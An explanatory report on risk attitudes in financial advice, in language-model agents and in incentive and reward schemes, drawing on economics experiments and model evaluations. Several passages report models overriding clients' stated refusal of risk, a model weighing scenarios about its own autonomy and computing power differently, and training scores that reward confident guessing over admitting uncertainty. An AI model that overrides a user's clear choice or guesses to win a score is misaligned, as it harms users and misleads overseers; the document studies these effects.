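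The Canadian clients took more risk than they would have without advice, which raised their expected returns. But the average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees, and Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Retail Financial Advice* that these fees offset the entire gain.

Robo-advisers can at least apply one rule consistently. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied investors who adopted a tool that built portfolios around their holdings and preferences. Those who had held too few stocks ended up with a wider range, lower volatility and better returns. Butt (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising (Digest summary)*, reports that investors who were already well diversified gained little, but that adopters in general became less prone to errors such as chasing trends and selling winners while holding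 on to losers. Before adopting the tool, adopters already traded more and had more money invested than other customers, so the benefits might not carry over to everyone.

These improvements are not evidence that the tool measured risk attitudes well. Spreading money across more stocks can lower risk without lowering the expected return, and any risk-averse investor would welcome that, however averse they are. An adviser needs to know the client's attitude only when less risk means a lower expected return.

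### Learning from a client's choices

Instead of asking clients about risk, a robo-adviser can infer their risk aversion from their choices. If a client chooses to hold 50% in stocks, solving the portfolio formula for risk aversion gives γ = 0.05/(0.5 × 0.0324), or about 3.1. But this assumes that the client expects a 5% premium. A client who holds 50% but expects 3% has a γ of about 1.9. If the robo-adviser assigns this client a γ of 3.1, it mistakes pessimism about the market for dislike of risk. Using its own 5% forecast, it will then recommend 50% in stocks, when 83% would match the client's risk aversion.

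Clients also make mistakes. *Robo-advising* (2019) models an investor who follows their true preferences only on average, so a single choice can't reveal their risk aversion. The robo-adviser improves its estimate by asking the investor to make more portfolio choices, but each request takes up the investor's time and effort. If it asks too rarely, it acts on an out-of-date estimate. The model also makes the strong assumption that mistakes average out. If someone consistently panics when prices fall, the software would overestimate their risk aversion.

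### Language models as financial advisers

Language models use clients' answers about risk very differently from the Canadian advisers. Ross and Lo gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked them to divide each client's money among 20 products. They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' details. For the share put in stocks, stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55% with the newer GPT-5.4. Age and time horizon usually ranked next, far behind risk tolerance, and income had little influence.

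Ross and Lo conclude that the models account for a client's willingness to take risk but neglect the client's capacity to bear it. They acknowledge that other researchers found the same pattern and think it broadly appropriate. The portfolio formula partly supports this view, since risk aversion is the only fact about the client that it includes. Regulators in the US and the EU nevertheless require advisers to consider capacity as well.

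Relying this heavily on one answer also means that noise in the answer affects the advice. Bakshi and colleagues took 800 real households from the American survey and asked seven current models for advice on each one twice, once with the household's 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. When the two answers differed, the recommended share in stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Including households whose answer stayed the same, the average change was about 20 points for clients under 40 and about 10 for those over 60, partly because the models limit how much older clients hold in stocks.

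Because risk scores are noisy, an adviser should adjust each client's score toward the average for people of similar age, income and wealth. These facts explain 21% of the variation in answers, leaving 79% unexplained. If the correlation of 0.47 measures reliability, true attitudes account for 47% of the variation, including the 21% that the facts explain and 26% that they don't. The adviser should therefore keep 0.26/0.79, or about a third, of the gap between a client's answer and the answer their circumstances predict. By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly. The excess is smaller if some people really did change their minds between 2007 and 2009. It also depends on how the models would respond to a perfectly reliable answer, which Bakshi and colleagues could only approximate.

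Telling the models that the answers were unreliable made most of them give steadier advice, but it also raised the average share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. Some of those clients had probably chosen the wrong statement, but others meant what they said, and the models overrode their clear refusal.

Asking the client worked much better. Bakshi and colleagues tested a scripted exchange in which the adviser asked about an answer that differed from the client's previous one. When the client said they had picked the wrong statement, the unwanted swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the change, the advice moved slightly more than it would have without the question. The scripted clients always replied clearly, but real clients may not know why their answer changed.

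## The risk attitudes of language-model agents and how they are set

A financial adviser built on a language model can ask its client about risk, but most agents aren't told their users' risk attitudes. Someone who types "book me a flight to Lisbon" hasn't said how much they would pay to avoid a tight connection, so the booking depends on the risk attitude the model already has.

### Where a model's risk attitude comes from

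Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, including financial advice, safety warnings and reports of economists' experiments on risk. They then train it on examples or ratings of good answers, which is called preference training. The company that deploys the model adds instructions, and so does the user. A model also learns to guess if its scoring never penalises wrong answers.

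Preference training seems to make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five risk tasks, 100 times each. In one task the model had $10 and could stake any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Each dollar staked gains about 15 cents on average. Some models always staked everything, while others staked little or nothing.

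Ouyang and colleagues then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2–8%, and the models stayed more cautious even when prompts told them to be risk-loving. When given transcripts of earnings calls, models with too much of this training also underestimated how much the companies planned to invest.

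This can't be the whole explanation, because the newest models have also had a lot of preference training and most of them are close to risk-neutral.

### Lottery tasks on current models

Mikaelson and colleagues gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie will switch to it between 9 and 10, so its measured certainty equivalent will be about 9.5. OpenAI's full-size models have moved toward that figure. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49.

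The newer models seem to choose by calculating the average payoff and following it. Most older models could do the calculation too, but details of the situation more often led them to choose against it. Among answers that followed the average, the share that ignored the situation entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

This habit makes models predictable. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 each gave almost the same certainty equivalent however Mikaelson and colleagues worded the question. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens across most rewordings, and by 1.5 depending on whether the researchers presented the sure amounts together or one at a time. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but higher figures in the results mean less stability.

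This kind of predictability may not serve users well. In one scenario, a fund manager investing schoolteachers' pensions chooses between a steady return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 gave up some average return for the steady fund, explaining that the teachers could not easily absorb a shortfall. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious here, but this was the only one of 21 situations that they clearly treated differently from a bare gamble of the same size. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13 realistic scenarios, especially those about its own autonomy, influence, energy and computing power.

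Even the more predictable models were more cautious with larger bets. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the average value to avoid the risk when it was worth $10 million. Over the same range, the share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who tested an agent on small sums would therefore underestimate its caution with large ones.

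Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. Each model chose between portfolios described by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, and had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster fitted the choices to the formula

score = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means more risk aversion. It ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. To see what such differences mean, take a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and another that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. GPT-4o has a β of 0.007, which gives scores of 4.1 and 2.4, so it should pick the safer portfolio. GPT-4o mini has a β of 0.004, which gives 4.5 and 6.5, so it should pick the riskier one. A company that switched between these two OpenAI models to save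 money would also change its clients' investments.

Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a third, plainly worse portfolio changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. This could change which one the model chose when it ranked those two nearly equal.

These results conflict less with the trend toward neutrality than they seem to. Buchanan and Foster's models could not reason before answering, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models moved closer to neutrality when they could write out their reasoning. Several of Buchanan and Foster's models were at least a generation older than those Mikaelson and colleagues tested. Investment was also the only setting that made even GPT-5.6 Sol clearly more cautious.

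*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models on more open-ended tasks, such as steering a drone in uncertain wind and deciding how urgently emergency patients need care, and found that some had consistent attitudes to risk. Lotteries remain a limited guide to how models handle such tasks. Mikaelson and colleagues also used only even odds, so their test can't show whether models, like people, take more risk when a gain is unlikely.

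### Choices for a user and choices in the model's own name

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. When the recipient was a person or another AI, the model had to estimate what that recipient would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents. A value of 9.5 means risk neutrality, and lower values mean more caution.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
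|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models (Opus 5, Gemini, Llama, Kimi K3 and GLM) were reliably more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, apparently on the assumption that people dislike risk, which is broadly right. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave up about a fifth of the average payoff, at the low end of the 20–50% that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe as common among people. None came near Buchak's default for strangers, which at its limit of r(0.5) = 1/6 would value the gamble at only 3.3 tokens.

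A model that guesses how people in general feel about risk is not deferring to any particular person, and it may adjust that guess badly for individual users. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI for Finance* that models' ratings of a user's appetite for investment risk varied significantly when only details such as country or gender changed.

These differences can be fragile, as tests of an older model show. In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) had copies of GPT-4o mini play a game in which "hare" always pays 8, while "stag" pays 9 if the other player also picks it and 1 otherwise. Stag pays more on average only if the other player is more than 87.5% likely to pick it. The model picked stag 61% of the time for itself and 76% when a teammate would share the result, whereas people had become more cautious for a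 teammate. Renaming the options A and B lowered those figures to 1% and 3%. When the model was instead told that it was a woman, it picked stag 63% of the time for itself and only 18% with a teammate.

### How far instructions move a model

The simplest way to change an agent's risk attitude is to tell it which one to have. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten models, including GPT-5, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*. They gave each model Holt and Laury's ten-row price list about 35 times under each of several instructions. One instruction was to be highly cautious, and another was to be an adventure-seeker who loves risk.

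Eight of the ten models changed their choices substantially between these two instructions. Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded, and DeepSeek-chat became risk-seeking when told to be cautious. Mazyaki and colleagues measure a model's responsiveness as the distance between its average answers under the two instructions. This measure ignores direction, so a model that moves the wrong way can still score well. A developer should separately check that the model moves in the instructed direction.

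Okada and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can be set to a chosen level of risk-taking between two extremes, which switching it from one extreme to the other doesn't show. They wrote eight personas with different attitudes to risk for Llama 3.3 70B, and the model's choices in their foraging game became steadily bolder from the most cautious persona to the most daring.

Instructions about risk can also change choices that they shouldn't affect. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, however you feel about risk. Instructions to be risk-averse made models bid too little, and instructions to be risk-seeking made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid far too much. A user who asked such an agent to be careful could lose an item they should have won.

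### The Clatterbuck report on fitting agents to users

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán wrote their 2024 report, with funding from OpenAI, before most of these measurements existed. They start from Iason Gabriel and colleagues' definition, under which an assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits the user when asked and in the way the user expects. Good results, user control and predictability all matter under this definition, but they can conflict. For example, a cautious saver who controlled every investment would probably choose safe ones each time and retire with less money.

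The report's case for copying the user's risk attitude is strongest for proxy agents. If an assistant sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, other people will treat its choices as that person's own.

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue for limits on the risks an agent takes for its user. They compare a reckless user to a driver who wants to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, and think a self-driving car should not comply. A reckless agent could also expose its developer to lawsuits, damage the developer's reputation and make the developer partly responsible for the harm. The driving example is less persuasive for private gambles, because a speeding car endangers other people. Limits on what users may do with their own money need a different defence, such as a developer's duty of care toward users or the chance that the agent has misjudged what they want.

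Three ways to fit an agent to its user's risk attitude are imitation learning, prompting and preference modelling, and each needs different data. Imitation learning trains the agent to act as the user has acted. It needs a record of the user's real decisions, and the agent will copy the user's mistakes along with their risk attitude. Prompting needs only a description such as "fairly cautious", but different models may respond to the same description differently. Preference modelling uses a person's choices between pairs of options to predict which they would prefer in new cases. It could capture finer differences than a description can, but it needs many comparisons.

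Clatterbuck and colleagues distrust choices between hypothetical lotteries, the easiest data to collect for preference modelling, and put more trust in people's general descriptions of themselves. They also advise against assuming that a formal theory of risk, such as Buchak's, is true of a user. They suggest starting by sorting users into general risk categories without machine learning, much as robo-advisers do.

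Researchers have since shown that training can give a model a chosen risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two values of β, one nearly risk-neutral (0.0001) and one more cautious (0.0045). For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly an investor with that β would prefer one to the other, then trained the model to match that preference. Its choices came close to both targets. But Buchanan and Foster picked the targets themselves, so they did not test the hard part of fitting an agent to a real user, which is finding out the user's attitude.

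*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models on constitutions, documents that describe how a model should behave. In one set of results, a declarative constitution raised a model's score on risk-averse questions from 0.53 to 0.95, while a procedural one raised it only to 0.68. The declarative constitution also raised the model's score on questions about short-sightedness from 0.33 to 0.70, so a developer who changes one attitude should check for changes in others. Such training also interests people who want risk-averse AIs as a safeguard against misaligned goals, an idea behind Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*.

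Developers can also adjust a model's risk attitude as it runs. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to make a model more cautious or bolder by changing its internal activity, without retraining it.

### What developers publish

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training, but acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude may not always live up to it. If a developer trains a model to accept a worse average result in return for less variance, the model applies the developer's attitude to cautious and daring users alike, which fits the required view.

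A company's policy doesn't guarantee that all its models will have the same risk attitude. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are both Anthropic models of the same generation, but in the token game only Opus 5 was more cautious when acting for people than when acting for itself.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. The model should also account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

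In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents given vague requests to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted an assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask when appropriate. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

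In effect, this approach applies the user's risk attitude, as far as the context reveals it, within limits that OpenAI sets by requiring care over side effects. That care matters most when an action can't be reversed. Asking the user takes the same time whether or not a booking is refundable, but a wrong guess about a non-refundable booking is permanent. The word "carefully" is also vague, so two developers could follow the same guidance and build agents with different levels of caution.

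### Three designs for a travel agent

Suppose an agent has to book a trip with its user's money. A direct flight costs £400. A route with a tight connection costs £250, with a 10% chance that the user misses it and pays another £900. A standby ticket costs £120, with a one-in-three chance that there is no seat and the user pays another £900. The user arrives on time in every case and cares only about the cost. The table shows the certain cost, calculated with Buchak's formula, that each of three users would find as bad as each option.

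| Option | Cautious user, r(p) = p² | Risk-neutral user, r(p) = p | Bold user, r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | £400 | £400 | £400 |
| Tight connection | £421 | £340 | £296 |
| Standby | £620 | £420 | £285 |

If users set the level of risk, the cautious user flies direct, the risk-neutral user takes the tight connection and the bold user flies standby. Each user gets the option they prefer if the agent has judged their attitudes correctly.

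A fixed default avoids measuring anyone's risk attitude. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol with no instructions about risk would probably book the tight connection for everybody. This would leave the cautious user £21 worse off and the bold user £11 worse off, by their own standards. A default of always flying direct would cost the risk-neutral user £60 and the bold user £115. If every user were like either the cautious or the risk-neutral one, the direct flight would be the better default only when more than 74% were cautious. Between 56% and 81% of the participants in Holt and Laury's experiments were risk-averse, but many were probably less averse than the cautious user here, which favours the tight connection.

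The third design lets users set the level within bounds. Suppose the developer allows any attitude from the cautious user's to risk neutrality. The bold user then gets the tight connection and loses £11 by their own standards. But a risk-neutral user whom the agent mistakes for a bold one also gets the tight connection instead of standby, which saves them £80 on average. The limit is worthwhile if more than about 12% of the users who seem bold are really risk-neutral. Errors of that size are plausible, given how often people change their answers to questions about risk.

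A developer could limit spending instead of the risk attitude. A cap of £600 would rule out both gambles without any estimate of the user's attitude, but it would also deny the risk-neutral user a saving of £60. The agent could preserve more choice by telling the user, before booking standby, that there is a one-in-three chance of paying £1,020 in total and asking whether to go ahead. A bold user could accept, and a user whom the agent had misjudged could refuse.

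## How reward schemes make a delegate take more risk than its principal wants

An agent can know exactly how much risk its user wants and still take more if the people who pay or train it reward its successes and ignore its failures. Economists first studied this problem in company owners, bankers and fund managers. The same reasoning applies to the scores that developers use to train language models.

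### Pay that ignores losses

Suppose a delegate manages 100 for a principal and earns 20% of anything above that:

pay = 0.2 × max(0, result − 100)

This pay rises with gains but doesn't fall with losses. Economists call such a payoff convex because its graph bends upward, in this case from flat below 100 to rising above it. A delegate with a convex payoff earns at least as much on average from a gamble as from a sure result equal to the gamble's average.

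The delegate can secure a result of 100 or take a gamble with an even chance of 60 or 130.

| | Sure result | Gamble fails | Gamble succeeds | Gamble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 60 | 130 | 95 |
| Delegate's pay | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Left for the principal | 100 | 60 | 124 | 92 |

The gamble is worse on average, but it is the only option that can pay the delegate anything. A principal who is risk-neutral in money loses 8 on average, with 5 coming from the poorer result and 3 from fees. A cautious principal with the risk function r(p) = p² values the gamble after fees at 60 + 0.25 × 64 = 76, and so loses 24. The delegate would even accept a 10% chance of 130 and a 90% chance of nothing, because that still pays the delegate 0.6 on average.

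*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes the same incentive in companies that borrow. Suppose an owner owes a lender 100 and the business has the two options above. The safe option leaves the owner nothing after repaying the loan. The gamble leaves the owner 30 half the time, and if it fails, limited liability means that the lender can't recover the missing 40 from the owner personally. On average, the owner gains 15 and the lender loses 20. Lenders who foresee this charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan, so owners end up bearing the cost. Selling shares avoids this problem, because shareholders take losses as well as gains, but a manager who owns only part of a company bears only part of the cost of its luxuries and so has a reason to overspend on them.

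### When convex pay makes a delegate more cautious

The economist Stephen Ross (2004) proved in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* that no pay schedule makes every expected-utility maximiser more willing to take risks. Convex pay therefore does not always encourage risk.

Let f(x) be the delegate's pay for a result x, and let A be the delegate's aversion to risk in their own pay. For a smooth pay schedule, their aversion to risk in the result is

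f′(x) × A(f(x)) − f″(x)/f′(x)

The second term, the effect of convexity, always reduces risk aversion. But the schedule also changes the first term. If pay rises steeply with results, each gamble puts more of the delegate's income at stake. And if the schedule pays the delegate little, they may be more averse to risk than they would be with higher pay, as poorer people often are.

For example, a delegate with no other income, whose utility is the square root of their pay, might have to choose between a sure result of 120 and an even chance of 100 or 145, which averages 122.5. Under the 20% scheme, the sure result pays 4, for a utility of 2. The gamble pays 0 or 9, for an expected utility of 1.5, so the delegate turns it down. If they earned a flat 4% of the whole result instead, the gamble would be slightly better, with an expected utility of 2.20 against 2.19 for the sure result. A principal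 with the same utility function would also want the gamble, so the convex scheme has made the delegate too cautious.

The delegate's risk aversion doesn't protect the principal in this way in the first example, because the sure result pays the delegate nothing. The gamble can't leave the delegate worse off, so even an extremely cautious one would take it. A delegate who has already earned a bonus may instead want to protect it.

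### Fund managers who fall behind

Mutual funds offer a way to test this. Their fees are usually a plain percentage of the money they manage, but investors put new money mainly into the funds with the best recent results. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) found that funds above the 80th percentile for their investment style attracted markedly more new money. Finishing near the top therefore brings in much more income than finishing in the middle, while finishing last may be little worse than finishing slightly below average.

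Fund managers have a reason to raise their fund's risk if they are behind at mid-year and to lower it if they are ahead. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) tested this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, using 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility over the rest of the year more than winning funds did. In an article for strategy+business, the researchers note one restraint on losing managers: they could lose their jobs if a gamble goes badly enough.

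Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the analysis with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Correlation between one day's returns and the next had biased the monthly estimates of volatility. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified a different bias. Sorting funds by their first-half results also partly sorts them by how much risk they took. Unusually high or low risk levels tend to move back toward the average, which can look like a deliberate change. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that trailing managers raised their risk.

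Chen and colleagues used daily data from 1999 to 2022 and found that both leading and trailing funds reduced risk in the second half of the year. Compared with funds in the middle, leading funds cut their annualised volatility by 0.421 percentage points and trailing funds by 0.337 points. Funds with larger leads made larger cuts. The leaders' cuts fit Chen and colleagues' model, in which only the leader changes strategy late in the contest, and only with a big enough lead. When there are many rivals, one of them is likely to get lucky, so a small lead isn't worth protecting. The model does not explain why trailing funds became more cautious, but Chen and colleagues suggest that managers of these funds feared dismissal.

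The evidence that leading managers protect their position is therefore stronger than the evidence that trailing managers gamble. Clients have reason to object to both, because both make a fund's risk depend partly on its manager's rank in June, which has nothing to do with how much risk the clients wanted.

### Experiments with other people's money

Laboratory experiments give clearer results because the experimenter controls the pay. In *Responsibility and Limited Liability in Decision Making for Others*, Füllbrunn and Luhan (2019) gave students €9 each and let them invest any part of it in a bet with a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Ouyang and colleagues later gave language models the same bet. The students also made the same decision for six clients, who each had €9.

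Students invested an average of €4.53 for themselves and, when their pay didn't depend on the client's result, €3.87 for each client. Another group, who earned 5% of their clients' gains and bore none of the losses, invested €6.85 per client. The incentive was small, since staking everything for all six clients earned a student only €2.25 on average, but it led them to invest more than they believed their clients would have chosen.

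With a 5% fee, investing still raised the clients' average earnings, so a risk-neutral client would have approved. Füllbrunn and Luhan therefore also tried a 50% fee, at which clients lost an average of 25 cents for every euro invested. The managers still invested €6.03. *Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020) found similar behaviour beyond students. In its large and varied sample, people responded to bonuses and to pay based on relative performance without much apparent concern for those who bore the risk, although some personality traits weakened the response.

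Competition for clients can make delegates take even more risk. In *An experimental study of the impact of competition for Other People's Money* (Agranov, Bisin and Schotter, 2014), two managers competed for one investor's money. The winner could put it in a safe project, which had a 90% chance of paying 7 tokens, or a risky one, which had a 50% chance of paying 10. The safe project paid more on average, 6.3 tokens compared with 5. Each manager promised the investor a return w and kept anything above it, so a manager expected 0.9 × (7 − w) from the safe project and 0.5 × (10 − w) from the risky one. The risky project therefore paid the manager more on average when w exceeded 3.25.

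Managers had to promise more than that to win business. The winning promise averaged 5.6. At that level, the manager earned an average of 1.26 from the safe project and 2.20 from the risky one, but the risky project cut the investor's average return from 5.04 to 2.80. Managers put 13% of investors' money into the risky project in the first round and 79% in the last, and averaged 66% over all 20 rounds.

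### Changing what the delegate earns

The most direct remedy is to make the delegate share losses. If the delegate in the first example also paid 20% of any shortfall below 100, they would either gain 6 or lose 8 from the gamble, an average loss of 1, so a risk-neutral delegate would refuse it. But few delegates can cover 20% of a large loss, and those who can might become more cautious than their principal.

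A cap on bonuses is easier to enforce but less effective. Capping the delegate's pay at 2 would lower its average pay from the gamble from 3 to 1, so it would still gain by gambling. *Compensation Schemes, Liquidity Provision, and Asset Prices* (Baghestanian, Gortner and Massenot, 2015) found that making traders liable for losses reduced price bubbles in experimental markets more than capping their bonuses did.

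Agranov and colleagues compared three remedies:

| Rule | Share of investors' money in the risky project |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 66% |
| Promised returns capped at 3 | 37% |
| Manager and investor split all proceeds | 39% |
| Manager commits to a project in public before the investor chooses | 14% |

The cap probably had so little effect because it barely changed the incentive. With a promise of 3, the safe project earned the manager 3.6 on average and the risky one 3.5. Splitting the proceeds gave managers a clear reason to choose the safe project, yet they still chose the risky one 11% or 21.5% of the time, depending on the set-up, which was far more often than with their own money. Agranov and colleagues attribute the difference to people being more careless with other people's money. Public commitment worked best because investors could avoid managers who chose the risky project. It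 requires that clients can recognise a bad risk and that managers can't change the plan afterwards.

Regulators have mostly relied on bonus caps. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union limited the bonuses of bank staff who take significant risks to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approve, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) explains. Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023) reports that banks seem to have raised fixed pay to compensate staff affected by the cap. It also reports that no field study had clearly identified the cap's effect on how much risk individuals take.

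Experiments at the Bank of England suggest that the effect of a bonus cap or a malus, a rule that reduces bonuses after poor results, depends on the rest of the pay scheme. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, found that people took less risk under either rule. In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019), they found that this reduction shrank or vanished when people had to reach a high performance target to earn any bonus, presumably because only a risky choice could reach it. Harris, Tanaka and Soane found with 253 participants that caps and maluses were also much less effective when bonuses depended on beating one's peers. When bonuses worked that way, people took less risk if they got one only when their whole team avoided a loss.

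### Scores that reward guessing

The scores developers use to train and compare language models can have the same flaw. A correct answer usually scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, even though a wrong answer may leave the user much worse off than no answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above 0.

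Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because scoring rewards guessing over abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but on average it scores better than "I don't know" when abstaining earns nothing.

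Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. Answering then beats abstaining if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t and simplifying gives p > t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. A model that is 60% sure should answer under the first penalty, where it would score 0.2 points on average, and abstain under the other two.

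How confident an agent should be before it answers depends on the user. Suppose someone asks whether a ticket is refundable. A correct answer saves them £100, a wrong one costs them £300, and "I don't know" leaves them where they were. If they are risk-neutral in money, they want an answer when the agent is more than 75% sure. A cautious user who weights a probability p of a correct answer as r(p) = p² values an answer at −300 + 400p², so they want one only when the agent is more than about 87% sure. A model trained with one fixed penalty for wrong answers would apply the same threshold to both users.

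Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that a single model can adapt to different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training for such thresholds. Earlier methods used a fixed penalty, and one needed a separate model for each penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple, moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

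A threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. A model that is 80% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of 75%, and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that a single penalty treats all errors as equally bad. An agent that gives the wrong departure gate would lose as many points as one that gives the wrong drug dose.

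A fund manager's own risk aversion may offset the risk-taking that convex pay encourages, but a model trained to maximise its average score has no such aversion, so Ross's result offers little reassurance here.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some developers choose a convex reward on purpose. Under a pass@K reward, a model makes K attempts at a problem and scores 1 if at least one is correct. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that users often ask several times and look for a good answer. If each attempt is independently correct with probability p, the average score is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

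On a single problem, this doesn't change which approach is best, because anything that raises p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, also raises the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. But it shifts training toward hard problems. With four attempts, raising p from 10% to 20% lifts the average score from 0.34 to 0.59, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds almost nothing.

The reward favours risk more directly when attempts earn graded scores and only the best one counts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) calls this extension max@K. Suppose one approach always scores 6, and another scores 10 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. The first averages twice as much on a single attempt, but the best of four attempts averages 10 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 7.6 with the second approach and still 6 with the first.

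That suits a user who can pick the best of four drafts, but not one whose agent gets a single attempt at a non-refundable booking and would average 3 instead of 6. In practice, training this way need not make single attempts worse. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that ordinary training led models to settle on safe, similar answers, while rewarding the best of several attempts kept them exploring and also improved their single-attempt scores. However, the problems in that study had right or wrong answers, and failed attempts did no damage. Before using such a model as an agent, a developer would need to measure the average and spread of its single-attempt results on tasks where failures do damage.

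## Sharing one risk among many people: the Arrow–Lind theorem

A delegate can take more risk than any of its principals would take alone without failing them. If the principals share the gains and losses, each bears only part of the gamble, so they may all want the delegate to accept a gamble that each would refuse alone.

### How two people can split a gamble

Economists analyse this using risk tolerance, τ, the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion, A, which measures how averse someone is to gambles of a given size in money. As a rough guide, someone with a risk tolerance of $1,000 is about indifferent to a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $500 (Smith 2004, *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*). For a small gamble with variance σ², the certainty equivalent is roughly the average result minus σ²/(2τ).

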